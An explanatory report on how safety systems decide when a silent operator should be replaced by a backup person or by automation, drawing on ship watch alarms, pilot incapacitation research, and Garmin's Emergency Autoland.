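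The same model shows why the mean response time is a poor guide. Suppose that nine able drivers in ten respond in 1.67 seconds on average, while the tenth is dozing and averages 15. The overall mean is still 3 seconds, but twenty seconds of silence now raises a 1% suspicion to only 28%, compared with 89% before. Yet the best wait falls to about 7.5 seconds, because a needless takeover does less harm than waiting for the dozing drivers would. If the harm of a needless takeover is set at 10 instead of 1, the best wait is about 28 seconds with the slow group and 17 without it. A designer needs to know how slow the slowest able operators are and how much harm a needless takeover does.

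The model assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, which it rarely does. The car approaching the lorry suffers no harm for 7 seconds, after which a crash is unavoidable. That hard limit overrides any longer wait that the formula recommends. The model also assumes that the fallback always works, that anyone who responds is fit to act, that a slow but able operator does no harm, and that having more time does not make people respond more slowly. The evidence contradicts at least the last of these assumptions. Designers also seldom know p or C precisely, so the model is more useful for judging whether a change should lengthen or shorten the wait than for calculating its length.

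### Prompting in stages

A rule can use prompts that start gently and become more insistent before a full takeover. A train's vigilance device, for example, shows a light, then sounds an alarm, then applies the brakes. The gentle stage barely interrupts an attentive operator, and the later ones reach people who missed it.

Stages are particularly useful when the wait is long. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* covers planned handovers, such as when leaving a motorway. Researchers have recommended giving drivers up to 60 seconds' notice of these. A single prompt that far ahead may leave drivers unsure how urgent the situation is, which could lead to risky takeovers. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a 32-driver simulator experiment on a three-stage design that first informs the driver, then warns, and finally commands. Some simulator evidence suggests that two-stage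 warnings leave drivers more aware of the situation and less stressed than a single warning does.

The machine can also act in stages. In a version of the earlier model with p = 0.01, the car can slow down before it takes over. Slowing down halves the harm from further delay and adds a loss of only 0.1 if it proves needless. The best plan is then to slow down after about 5.7 seconds and take over fully after about 12.6. Compared with the single-step rule, drivers who are able to respond get two more seconds to do so, needless full takeovers fall from 3% to 1.5% of prompts, and the total expected loss falls by about a tenth.

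All the stages together must fit within the hard limit. If the danger is a few seconds away, the first prompt should be the loudest.

### Assuming that nobody will act

For the fastest faults, nuclear plant designers avoid the trade-off by assuming that operators will do nothing useful for a set period, often 30 minutes, and building automatic systems that can keep the plant safe until it ends. The industry calls this taking no credit for operator action. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, applies this to any fault that needs a response in less than about 30 minutes. It quotes guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. The rule affects the size of the equipment, since a cooling system, for example, needs enough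 water to last the whole period without help.

ONR explains that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The 30 minutes give operators time to work out what is happening before anything depends on their actions. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators take. The period starts when the control room shows that a safety system is needed, whereas European regulators' reference levels count from the fault itself.

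The hard limit still applies after the period ends. Suppose an alarm sounds and someone must start a pump within 50 minutes. The designer may count on the operators only from minute 30, which leaves 20 minutes to carry out the task. If they are likely to need 40 minutes to diagnose the fault, only 10 remain. If the task takes longer than the time left, the designer has to automate it or change the plant.

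Operators may still act earlier if they see the need, including by starting a safety system by hand. The design should prevent them from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly, to protect the plant from a hasty mistake.

The approach depends on a fallback that can keep the system safe for a long time, such as a reactor's supply of cooling water. A car approaching a stopped lorry has no such fallback. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks. It may accept that a crane driver can respond in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already at the controls, the faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. A car driver who has been watching a film meets almost none of these conditions but often has only seconds to respond.

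## Handing control to a second person

Many no-response rules require a call to a backup operator when the waiting time runs out. A person can deal with trouble that no designer foresaw, but must first hear the call, reach the controls and work out what is happening, while the ship or aircraft keeps moving.

### The alarm on a ship's bridge

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set out the clearest written rule of this kind in *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002). The rule covers the officer who keeps watch on the bridge, often alone at night, while the autopilot holds the course.

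The master (the ship's captain) sets how long the alarm system stays silent after each reset, between 3 and 12 minutes. Then a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer does not press a reset button, an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later. After another 15 seconds, an alarm loud enough to wake someone sleeping sounds in the quarters of the master or a backup officer. After a further 90 seconds, it sounds for other crew members who could help.

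| What happens | Time since last reset, shortest setting | Time since last reset, longest setting | Distance covered at 15 knots, longest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min | 3.00 nautical miles |
| Alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s | 3.06 |
| Alarm sounds for the master or backup officer | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s | 3.13 |
| Alarm sounds for other crew | 5 min | 14 min | 3.50 |

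The worst case is an officer who collapses just after a reset. On the longest setting, nobody else hears an alarm for 12.5 minutes, and a ship at 15 knots covers about 3.1 nautical miles in that time. The master then has to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues estimated that this takes 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency, so the total is more than 15 minutes and nearly 4 nautical miles. Many captains would still be on their way when the 90 seconds ran out and the alarm woke the rest of the crew. On larger ships, the installer may extend that interval to 3 minutes to give the master time to arrive.

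Almost all of the delay comes before the prompt. The waiting time, from the light to the master's alarm, is only 30 seconds, so shortening it would save very little time. Cutting the dormant period to 3 minutes would alert the master after 3.5 minutes, by which time the ship would have travelled 0.9 nautical miles. But an officer who relied on the button alone would have to press it about 80 times in a four-hour watch instead of 20, and might well start doing so by habit, as train drivers do.

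The standard rules out some of the ways people defeat a dead man's pedal. Holding a reset button down does not prolong the dormant period. The buttons have to be at places on the bridge with a proper view out. Nobody can silence the alarm from a cabin, so a master who wants to stop it has to go up to the bridge, and will find the officer there. Some systems also have an emergency button that an officer who feels ill can use to call for help immediately.

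If nobody comes, the alarms go on sounding and the ship goes on sailing, because the standard does not include an automatic fallback.

### Groundings with the alarm off

The system also has an off setting and an automatic mode, in which it runs only while the autopilot is steering. SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, requires the alarm to operate whenever the ship is under way at sea, even when an officer is steering by hand and is presumably awake. In automatic mode, the alarm would also switch off if the autopilot disconnected. According to Lloyd's Register, which inspects and classifies ships, the IMO concluded that a ship could not use this mode and comply with SOLAS, and advised against using the mode until it had revised the standard.

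On 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran aground at about 16 knots at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway, and came to rest seven metres from a cabin (Schuler, 2025, *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*). None of the 16 people on board was hurt. The second officer told police that he had fallen asleep while alone on watch, according to the local force's statement, *Politiet har siktet en person etter at lasteskip gikk på grunn* (Politiet i Trøndelag, 2025). He also said no alarm had sounded. An inspection confirmed that the watch alarm was off (The Maritime Executive, 2025, *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded*).

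If the alarm had been on, its sound on the bridge might have woken him. The delay before it alerted the master would have depended on the setting. At 16 knots, the ship would have covered 3.3 nautical miles in that time on the longest setting and 0.9 on the shortest. In a fjord, that difference can determine whether anyone has time to turn the ship.

The cargo ship Kairit nearly had a similar accident in October 2024. The *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), by Malta's marine accident investigators (MSIU), describes how the chief officer, on watch since midnight, sent a seaman on a routine safety check and then fell asleep in his seat. When the master came to the bridge at 6.50 am, alarms were ringing and the ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course, heading for the Danish coast. He corrected the course in time. The watch alarm, which would have alerted people elsewhere on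 the ship, was off. Under the IMO standard, only the master should have access to its setting. This stops a tired officer from disabling the alarm but doesn't help if the master leaves it off.

Some smaller vessels have no watch alarm. The captain of the Eileen Rita, a fishing boat returning to Boston, adjusted the autopilot at about 7 a.m., meaning to correct the heading again later, then sat down and fell asleep. The boat ran aground at 7.31, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. It had no watch alarm, and the law did not require one. According to Baird Maritime's *Captain's exhaustion ends in fishing vessel grounding*, the agency concluded that an alarm might have woken the captain. Even on the IMO's longest setting, an alarm in the crew's quarters would have sounded at about 7.13, leaving about 18 minutes to act.

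### One pilot taking over from the other

In an airliner, the backup operator is usually in the next seat, with a full set of controls, and has been following the flight. On 19 October 2022, the first officer of an Embraer 175 became incapacitated while flying the aircraft, about three minutes after take-off from Dublin. According to the Irish investigators' report, *Serious Incident involving a Embraer E175-200 STD, Registration PH-EXI* (AAIU, 2024), the commander took over the flying, asked the cabin attendants to help the first officer, declared an emergency, returned to Dublin and landed normally.

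The commander was the senior pilot and had an obvious emergency to deal with. Taking over is harder when the colleague is still sitting upright and talking, and may object. In the survey by Roelen and colleagues, pilots recalled noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about once a year on average, but taking control because of it only about once every four years. These averages are rough, and many cases may not have called for a takeover.

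Asking is easier. Over their careers, respondents had asked colleagues whether they were too tired to fly about 43 times on average, and whether they were too ill about 9 times.

Rank adds to a copilot's doubt about taking control, because if the captain turns out to be well, the copilot has in effect declared a superior unfit to fly. The two-communication rule makes the decision less personal, since the copilot can point to two unanswered calls instead of an impression. The rule does not help if the captain gives plausible answers or if the other pilot is outside the cockpit.

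### The cockpit door

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was cruising over Spain on its way from Frankfurt to Seville when the captain went to the toilet. The first officer had a seizure almost as soon as the captain had left, according to the Spanish investigators' *Final Report A321 (D-AISO), en-route, NE of Madrid Spain, 17 February 2024* (CIAIAC, 2025). An undiagnosed neurological condition caused the seizure (Malta's air accident bureau, BAAI, *Single Pilot Operations?*). For about ten minutes, no pilot was in control of the aircraft, which had 205 people on board. The autopilot kept the flight stable (Stambaugh, 2025, *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*).

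Nobody outside the cockpit knew that the first officer had fallen ill. When the captain came back after eight minutes, he entered the normal door code several times, but the door stayed shut and nobody answered the intercom. He then used the emergency code. Before its countdown ended, the first officer managed to open the door by hand, according to *A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024*, a summary of the investigation. The captain found him visibly ill and diverted to Madrid, where the first officer went to hospital.

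The cockpit door has two entry codes, with opposite rules for what happens when nobody responds. The normal code only sounds a buzzer, and the door stays locked unless a pilot inside releases it, as under management by consent. The emergency code starts a countdown, after which the door unlocks unless the pilot inside refuses. Silence counts as permission in this case because it most likely means that the pilot cannot respond.

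A hijacker could force the emergency code out of a crew member, so a switch in the cockpit lets the pilot keep the door locked and block the keypad for several minutes. On 24 March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used this protection to keep out the captain, who had left the cockpit during cruise. The copilot set the autopilot to descend and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

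The door's designers assumed that a pilot who refused entry would be protecting the aircraft. A no-response rule cannot correct that mistake, because the operator did respond. Removing the switch would let in a captain who had been locked out, but also a hijacker who had the code.

Another solution is never to leave a pilot alone in the cockpit. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, used to require a cabin crew member to stay there whenever one pilot left, but later changed the procedure, according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision*. Under the old procedure, the crew member would have seen the first officer's seizure begin and could have opened the door for the captain. A flight attendant might not be able to overpower a pilot intent on crashing, but could try to let the captain in.

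### Cruise with one pilot at the controls

The proposals for one-pilot cruise would routinely leave one pilot alone at the controls, as on the Lufthansa flight, but for much longer than ten minutes. In the version that researchers studied for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the other pilot could be off duty for up to 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up and return to work.

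Manufacturers argue that aircraft are already automated enough to make this step reasonable with new systems, procedures and training. Airbus says it already has autopilots that keep working after failures that would disconnect an ordinary one. Pilots' unions oppose the plan. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them at European level, wants two pilots at the controls because each checks the other's work and can take over at once.

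Niedermeier and Buch ran two simulator experiments. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025), nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich with a first officer alone at the controls. The captain was off duty in a briefing room or coffee bar and came back about two minutes after a call. Each crew flew one scenario in which a sick passenger gradually got worse and another in which two hydraulic systems failed one after the other.

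First officers found it much easier to decide when to call the captain if there was a clear trigger. Most called immediately when the first hydraulic warning appeared, as their checklist required. When a passenger fell sick, the decision depended more on judgement, and the timing of the call varied. Almost all the pilots worried about waking a colleague without good reason, and first officers said this would be worse if the colleague was the captain. Pilots also feared that airlines might come to plan longer flights around these rest periods, in which case waking a colleague could prevent the flight from reaching its destination within legal duty limits. They wanted criteria for waking a colleague that left as little as possible to judgement.

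Pilots flying alone also had nobody to cross-check their actions. In one run, a first officer dealing with the first hydraulic failure accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because of the warning that followed. Several pilots said the hydraulic failures would have been far harder to handle in an older Airbus. This supports the manufacturers' argument that automation can make up for some of the help a second pilot would give, but only for the most modern aircraft.

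### The first minutes after waking

Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), which brings together the results of the EASA study. Its strength varies between people and situations, and pilots may overestimate how well they can perform. European guidance already allows one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, with 20 minutes to recover before taking control. In one-pilot cruise, the resting pilot would be off duty for longer and could be more deeply asleep when called.

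*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes an experiment to measure the effect. Crews flew an Airbus A320 simulator early in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep. The first officer slept in the cockpit while electrodes recorded the stages of sleep. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and three minutes later an engine caught fire. In two other crews, the first officer had been awake for about an hour when the fire began.

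| Average time from the start of the engine fire | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) | First officer awake for about 4 minutes (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew presses the fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Crew releases the first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Crew releases the second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Fire warning clears | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The urgent steps took almost the same time in both groups. The difference in the last row comes mostly from one crew, which took 11 minutes to clear a warning, a step that is not urgent. The result is encouraging but weak, because the researchers planned for ten crews and could recruit only five. In the two woken crews with usable sleep recordings, the first officers woke from the lightest stage of sleep, so the experiment did not test someone woken from deep sleep.

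One of the three woken first officers said he was not fit to act, and his captain dealt with the fire alone. This matters more for a no-response rule than the averages do, because if the captain had been unconscious, the flight would have depended on that first officer. Three crews are too few to estimate a rate, but this case shows that the rule cannot assume a woken pilot is ready to take over.

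Four of the five captains in the experiment reported high fatigue while alone at the controls, and several pilots believed they had briefly dozed off. Captains moved less and contacted the cabin less often than they would have liked, to avoid waking the first officer. They also hesitated to end the rest period even when they recognised that the airport closure required it.

Crews may ignore a fixed recovery time meant as a precaution against grogginess. In the A350 experiment, captains were not supposed to act or take part in decisions for 15 minutes after the call. Five of the nine broke this rule in the scenario with the sick passenger, and six did so after the hydraulic failures. These captains had not slept, so they had little reason to feel unfit, and a groggy captain might hold back more. However, several pilots thought that adrenaline would wake them sooner and that nobody would sit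 idle for 15 minutes in a real emergency.

If the pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated, the aircraft needs to fly safely on its own for a long time. Suppose a monitoring system detects the problem in 90 seconds, the average time a colleague took in the 1971 simulator study. If the resting pilot then needs 20 to 35 minutes to recover, they are fully fit about 22 to 37 minutes after the incapacitation. At 480 knots, the aircraft flies roughly 170 to 290 nautical miles in that time. Until sensors can detect incapacitation reliably, flight attendants could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might arrive almost 15 minutes after the problem begins and could miss a subtle case. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

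Needing the toilet becomes a safety problem when one pilot flies alone while the other sleeps. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, but the pilot at the controls has to stay strapped in, possibly for longer. A pilot who cannot wait may have to hand control to a colleague who has just woken up.

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could yet show that one-pilot cruise was as safe as flying with two pilots. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems under development, so they could not establish whether those systems would solve the problems. EASA accepted the conclusion, taking current cockpits as its reference. It now plans to focus on introducing better cockpit technology on two-pilot flights, and will return to one-pilot cruise only if experience on those flights proves the safety benefit.

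### When one event disables both people

A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both people, can be a far greater threat than two separate illnesses. The upper estimate for pilots aged 55 to 64 is about one sudden incapacitation per million hours. At that rate, two pilots would independently become ill in the same hour about once in a trillion flight hours. A shared cause that arose only once in a billion hours would disable both pilots about a thousand times as often.

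In the Helios Airways accident of 14 August 2005, both pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The Boeing 737 had taken off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual, and the cabin did not pressurise as the aircraft climbed. The pilots misread the warning. After they lost consciousness, the autopilot followed the planned route to Athens and circled there until the fuel ran out. A flight attendant using portable oxygen reached the controls only minutes before the first engine stopped. All 121 people on board died.

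Airlines can protect against some causes that would incapacitate both pilots. Many have the pilots eat different meals, for example, so that food poisoning is less likely to affect both. Fatigue is harder to protect against, because two pilots on the same roster have often both had too little sleep.

A loss of cabin pressure is more dangerous when one pilot is asleep. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid decompression. Zon and Roelen doubt that 15 seconds is enough for the resting pilot to wake up, realise what is happening and put on a mask. Roelen and colleagues suggest that the resting pilot might sleep with the mask on, and that the aircraft must be able to descend to breathable air by itself.

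### Who is in charge

Calling several people makes it more likely that someone can help, but those who respond need to know who should do what. A pilot who returns from sleeping to find a colleague unconscious may still be groggy when asking the cabin crew for help. Flight attendants who do not realise this may wait for instructions that the pilot is not yet ready to give. Roelen and colleagues call this a "leadership vacuum" and recommend that pilots and cabin crew discuss it before the flight.

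A recovery period creates a similar problem between the pilots, since the first officer may have to choose between deciding alone and losing time. In the A350 experiment, the captain kept legal responsibility for the flight but was not supposed to decide anything for 15 minutes. In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted without waiting, and in 4 of those 8, the crew later changed the destination. One first officer had chosen Lisbon, overlooking a runway restriction that would have meant landing with a strong tailwind. Another kept flying towards Iceland after both hydraulic failures to wait for the captain, which took the aircraft further from the airports in Britain. Niedermeier and Buch suggest that the crew agree on possible diversion airports before the captain leaves, which could allow the first officer to divert without waiting.

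On a cargo ship, the master's alarm and the general crew alarm may sound at the same time, so each person who hears them could assume that somebody else is already going to the bridge. But the alarms stop only when somebody on the bridge resets the system, so if they continue, everyone can tell that nobody has done so.

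## Handing control to an automatic system in aircraft

If no second person reaches the controls, an automatic system has to fly the aeroplane. A train can brake to a halt and a ship can stop its engines and drift, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. The system must therefore keep it flying and, if no pilot recovers, land it before the fuel runs out.

Keeping the aircraft flying is the easier half of the task, because an ordinary autopilot can do it for hours. On 25 October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart flew for nearly four hours while neither pilot answered the radio, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Investigators concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the pilots, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. In 2023, a Cessna Citation flew on autopilot for nearly two hours after what was probably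 a similar failure, and four people died (AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash*).

The Learjet accident inspired Garmin, a maker of cockpit electronics, to develop Emergency Autoland, which chooses an airport, flies there and lands with no help from anyone on board. Regulators first certified it in 2020, for small aircraft that often carry only one pilot.

### How Emergency Autoland takes over

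Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the cabin loses pressure, the flight becomes unstable or the pilot gives no input for a long time, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). The exact settings vary between aircraft. The table combines information from that notice with King Air magazine's (2023) timings for the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop.

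| Trigger | What happens before Autoland starts |
|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | A delay of up to 10 seconds, in case it was an accident |
| Nobody touches the Garmin controls for 20 minutes | A message appears. After 1 minute it turns amber and a chime sounds. After 30 more seconds it turns red and Autoland starts |
| The cabin loses pressure above 20,000 feet | The aircraft turns and descends to 15,000 feet. Autoland starts if the crew does nothing for 1 minute after it levels off |
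| The aircraft flies erratically | The autopilot levels the aircraft and the system checks for a response. Autoland starts if there is none |

The inactivity trigger is slow. If a pilot collapses just after pressing a button, Autoland does not start for 21.5 minutes, and at 250 knots the aircraft covers about 90 nautical miles in that time. A shorter interval would needlessly interrupt fit pilots during quiet periods of cruise.

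When cabin pressure fails, the emergency descent mode starts down at once, without first waiting for the pilot to respond. A pilot at 25,000 feet typically has three to five minutes of useful consciousness, according to *Autoland in Practice*, an article from the flight training company BGS, and waiting would use up that time. A needless descent does little harm, and the denser air at 15,000 feet gives the pilot a chance to recover. The system then waits before taking the bigger step of landing the aircraft.

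Once active, Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to 7700, the general emergency code, and broadcasts a Mayday on the frequency the pilot last used. It then flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless high ground is close. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's notice *Emergency Autoland Overview*, this pause gives controllers time to move other aircraft. A second message gives the position, the chosen airport and runway, the minutes to landing, and the nature of the emergency, "pilot incapacitation". Autoland sends further messages every five minutes on the emergency frequency and, once the aircraft is close to the airport, every 90 seconds on the airport's own frequency.

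The system searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's fuel range if that is shorter. It considers only airports with a published satellite-guided approach, and weighs runway length, wind, weather and terrain. It is unlikely to choose an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. If no airport qualifies, it keeps flying and searching, and climbs if necessary.

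During an automatic landing, the screens show passengers what is happening and how to talk to air traffic control. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, a guide for EASA, stresses that whoever sits in front must keep their hands and feet off the controls, which move by themselves. On a King Air, the system extends the first flaps below 190 knots, the landing gear below 160 and the landing flaps below 140. After touchdown it brakes, steers along the centre line and shuts down the engines as the aircraft slows below 5 knots. The aircraft is left blocking the runway, but no turning propellers endanger rescuers.

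A pilot who recovers can cancel at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button once. The system does not check whether the pilot is fit, so a confused pilot could also cancel it. Garmin worried more about frightened passengers. Phil Straub, head of the company's aviation division, told The Air Current that the touchscreen is designed partly to keep passengers away from the flight controls and the disconnect button.

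### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to a statement from its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland then engaged automatically, and the pilots left them on.

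Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. In one broadcast, it gave the aircraft's position as two miles south of the airport, reported pilot incapacitation and predicted a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft flew a wide circle before lining up with the runway. Another pilot in the area heard a voice on the emergency frequency report the loss of pressure. The speaker seemed to be talking through an oxygen mask.

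According to AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?*, the crew wanted to change frequency but could not because Autoland had locked their radio to the emergency frequency, and a pilot in another aircraft had to tell them that they would need to cancel Autoland first. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. It landed normally, with emergency vehicles waiting. Both pilots were well, and the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day.

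### Inferring a pilot's state from indirect signs

The system did not measure the pilots' condition. It had only a cabin pressure reading, which indicates a possible cause of incapacitation, and the fact that nobody had cancelled. In most emergencies, that silence would be good evidence that something was wrong with the crew. Here the pilots first put on their masks, as fit pilots should, but this does not count as a response. They then chose not to cancel.

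The mistake caused harm because people on the ground acted on the message. The Civil Aviation Authority tells controllers and airports to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland is active. A broadcast that the pilot had not responded would have been true and would have brought the same help. The mistake did not endanger the landing, since the aircraft would have flown the same path if the pilots had been unconscious.

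The design also gave the crew no way to signal that they were well but wanted the automation to continue. They could only cancel everything or leave everything running, and Buffalo River Aviation cited this all-or-nothing design as one reason for its pilots' choice. One AvBrief reader proposed an "I ain't dead yet" button. Like a "no" button on a simpler prompt, it would distinguish a fit pilot who agrees with the automation from one who has collapsed.

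Healthy pilots would probably use such a button more often than sick pilots use Autoland. Casey and Casey, in *He Says, She Says*, estimate that aircraft with Autoland had flown roughly 250,000 hours in total by December 2025. The rate of total incapacitation on US airlines, 0.45 per million hours, implies about 0.1 cases in that time. Private pilots may well have a higher rate, but even at several times that figure, the most likely number of cases is zero.

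The known activations fit this estimate. Besides the Colorado flight, *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), by the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), describes a Cirrus jet that hit an unidentified object while approaching Austin, Texas, in September 2024. Autoland activated twice, for 10 seconds each time, and the pilot landed the aircraft. The pilots were conscious on both flights.

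Pilots do become incapacitated in this kind of aircraft. AIN reported in September 2026 that a passenger had safely landed an older King Air in 2024 after the pilot died of cardiac arrest in flight. The button is for passengers who could not do that, which is most of them.

### Whether the pilots should have taken over

Buffalo River Aviation defended its crew by saying they faced cloud, mountains, ice, and a loss of pressure whose cause they did not know. The pilots monitored the automatic system and were ready to take control if it failed. US rules allow a pilot in command to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

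Joe Casey, a flight instructor who has run thousands of decompression exercises, accepts that the crew broke no rule he knows of but dislikes the example they set. In his experience, the pilots who handle these emergencies best fly the aircraft by hand first and use the automation afterwards. He also does not consider the flight a true save, because he expects the crew would have landed safely without Autoland. Deanna Casey, also an instructor, defends the crew's decision not to take over from Autoland as one of several correct choices, made under stress with information that critics lack. But she would probably have taken over herself, and she expects that pilots will be trained to do so in future.

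The best argument for taking over is that regulators certified Autoland to a lower standard than the systems that land airliners in fog. Those airliners have two or three copies of critical equipment. Garmin argued that requiring the same of Autoland would put it out of reach for small aircraft, and that a lower standard was acceptable because a flight without a working pilot has little chance of landing safely otherwise. American and European regulators generally agreed. The King Air's flight manual therefore limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

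Whether an automatic landing system makes a flight safer depends on the pilot's condition. Suppose, for illustration, that the system crashes in one landing out of 1,000. If the only pilot is unconscious, using it reduces the risk of a crash from near certainty to 0.1%. But if two healthy pilots would crash in one emergency landing out of 100,000, handing control to the system makes a crash 100 times as likely. Nobody knows the real figures, which depend on the weather and the crew.

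Autoland cannot detect other aircraft or vehicles on the runway, and older software may choose a runway that is closed. It will not abandon a landing, even if the runway is blocked. The flight manual supplement does not mention this, so a crew monitoring the approach might not have known to watch for it. The workshop that installed the system could not have tested it from start to finish either, because a real activation creates an emergency (Anglisano, *Colorado Autoland*).

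The pilots therefore had the strongest reason to leave the system on in the first few minutes, when they were in icing cloud over mountains, had just put on their masks and did not know what had broken. They had less reason once the aircraft was circling near an airport with a 6-knot wind, because a pilot flying by hand could then have spoken to the tower and gone around if something had blocked the runway.

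After the landing, the FAA said it was investigating, and the US accident investigators said they were gathering information to decide whether to investigate (ABC News (2025)). Neither agency appears to have published findings by October 2026. Garmin said it would learn from the event, and Straub acknowledged that the event had made the company revisit some assumptions.

In September 2026, the FAA and EASA approved Autoland for the Pilatus PC-12 Pro, a single-engine turboprop (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Within days, the FAA also approved it for the Epic E1000 AX, which has several activation buttons around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). More than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland, up from just over 800 in mid-2024, but the Colorado landing remains its only recorded real-world use (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft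 Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

### Automatic descent

Some larger aircraft have a fallback only for lost cabin pressure. It brings the aircraft down to thicker air, where the pilots may recover, and leaves the rest to them. IFATCA describes versions from Airbus and from Dassault, which makes business jets. The table compares them with Garmin's descent mode on the King Air. Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air has the same pressure as the cabin.

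| System | What starts the descent | Sideways movement | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin | Cabin altitude above 12,500 feet | Turns 90° left | 15,000 feet |
| Dassault | Cabin altitude of 9,700 feet or more, with the autopilot on | Turns 90° left | 15,000 feet |
| Airbus A350 | No crew response within 15 seconds of the alert | Holds its heading, or moves about 3 nautical miles right of the planned route | 10,000 feet, or higher over high ground |

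Airbus's 15-second wait suits a two-pilot crew trained to put on oxygen masks at once. A designer could not risk a much longer wait, because at 35,000 feet a crew that has not responded by then may no longer be able to.

Of these descents, only Garmin's is followed by a landing, which Autoland performs. After the others, if the pilots stay unconscious, the aircraft runs out of fuel sooner than it would at cruising altitude, because jet engines burn more fuel in denser air.

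### Automatic collision avoidance

An impending collision leaves pilots much less time to act than a loss of cabin pressure. When the collision avoidance system on airliners, usually called TCAS, issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend, the pilots normally fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus also offers an autopilot mode, first certified on the A380 in 2009, that flies the manoeuvre unless a pilot disconnects the autopilot. This removes the delay while a surprised pilot reacts.

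Sources disagree about whether an aircraft under Autoland obeys these instructions. IFATCA writes that it can, but the Civil Aviation Authority states that it does not, and the FAA states that the two systems are not linked. It is safer to rely on the regulators, because IFATCA's source is a magazine article. If the regulators are right, the other aircraft must do all the avoiding, and its crew may be told to climb and then told to descend instead because the Autoland aircraft has not moved as expected.

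The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it at any time.

Fighter pilots dive toward the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a collision avoidance system that kept interrupting them. The designers of the automatic system for preventing ground collisions therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing the crash third. As a result, the system acts at the last possible moment.

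A simplified example shows how late that can be. Suppose a fighter dives at 30 degrees at 300 metres per second, so that it loses 150 metres of height each second. A 5 g pull leaves about 40 metres per second squared to bend its path upward once gravity has taken its share. The aircraft then follows a curve with a radius of 300² / 40 = 2,250 metres, and levelling out costs

2,250 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 300 metres

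of height. A system that begins to pull up at 600 metres has two seconds in hand. A pilot who means to pull out at 800 metres never notices it.

Because Auto GCAS acts late, it also has little need to detect whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixated on a target. No fit pilot would still be diving at that height. In a cockpit video made public in 2016, a student blacks out in a hard turn and the aircraft dives at more than 600 knots. The instructor calls for a recovery over the radio, and the system pulls the aircraft out of the dive.

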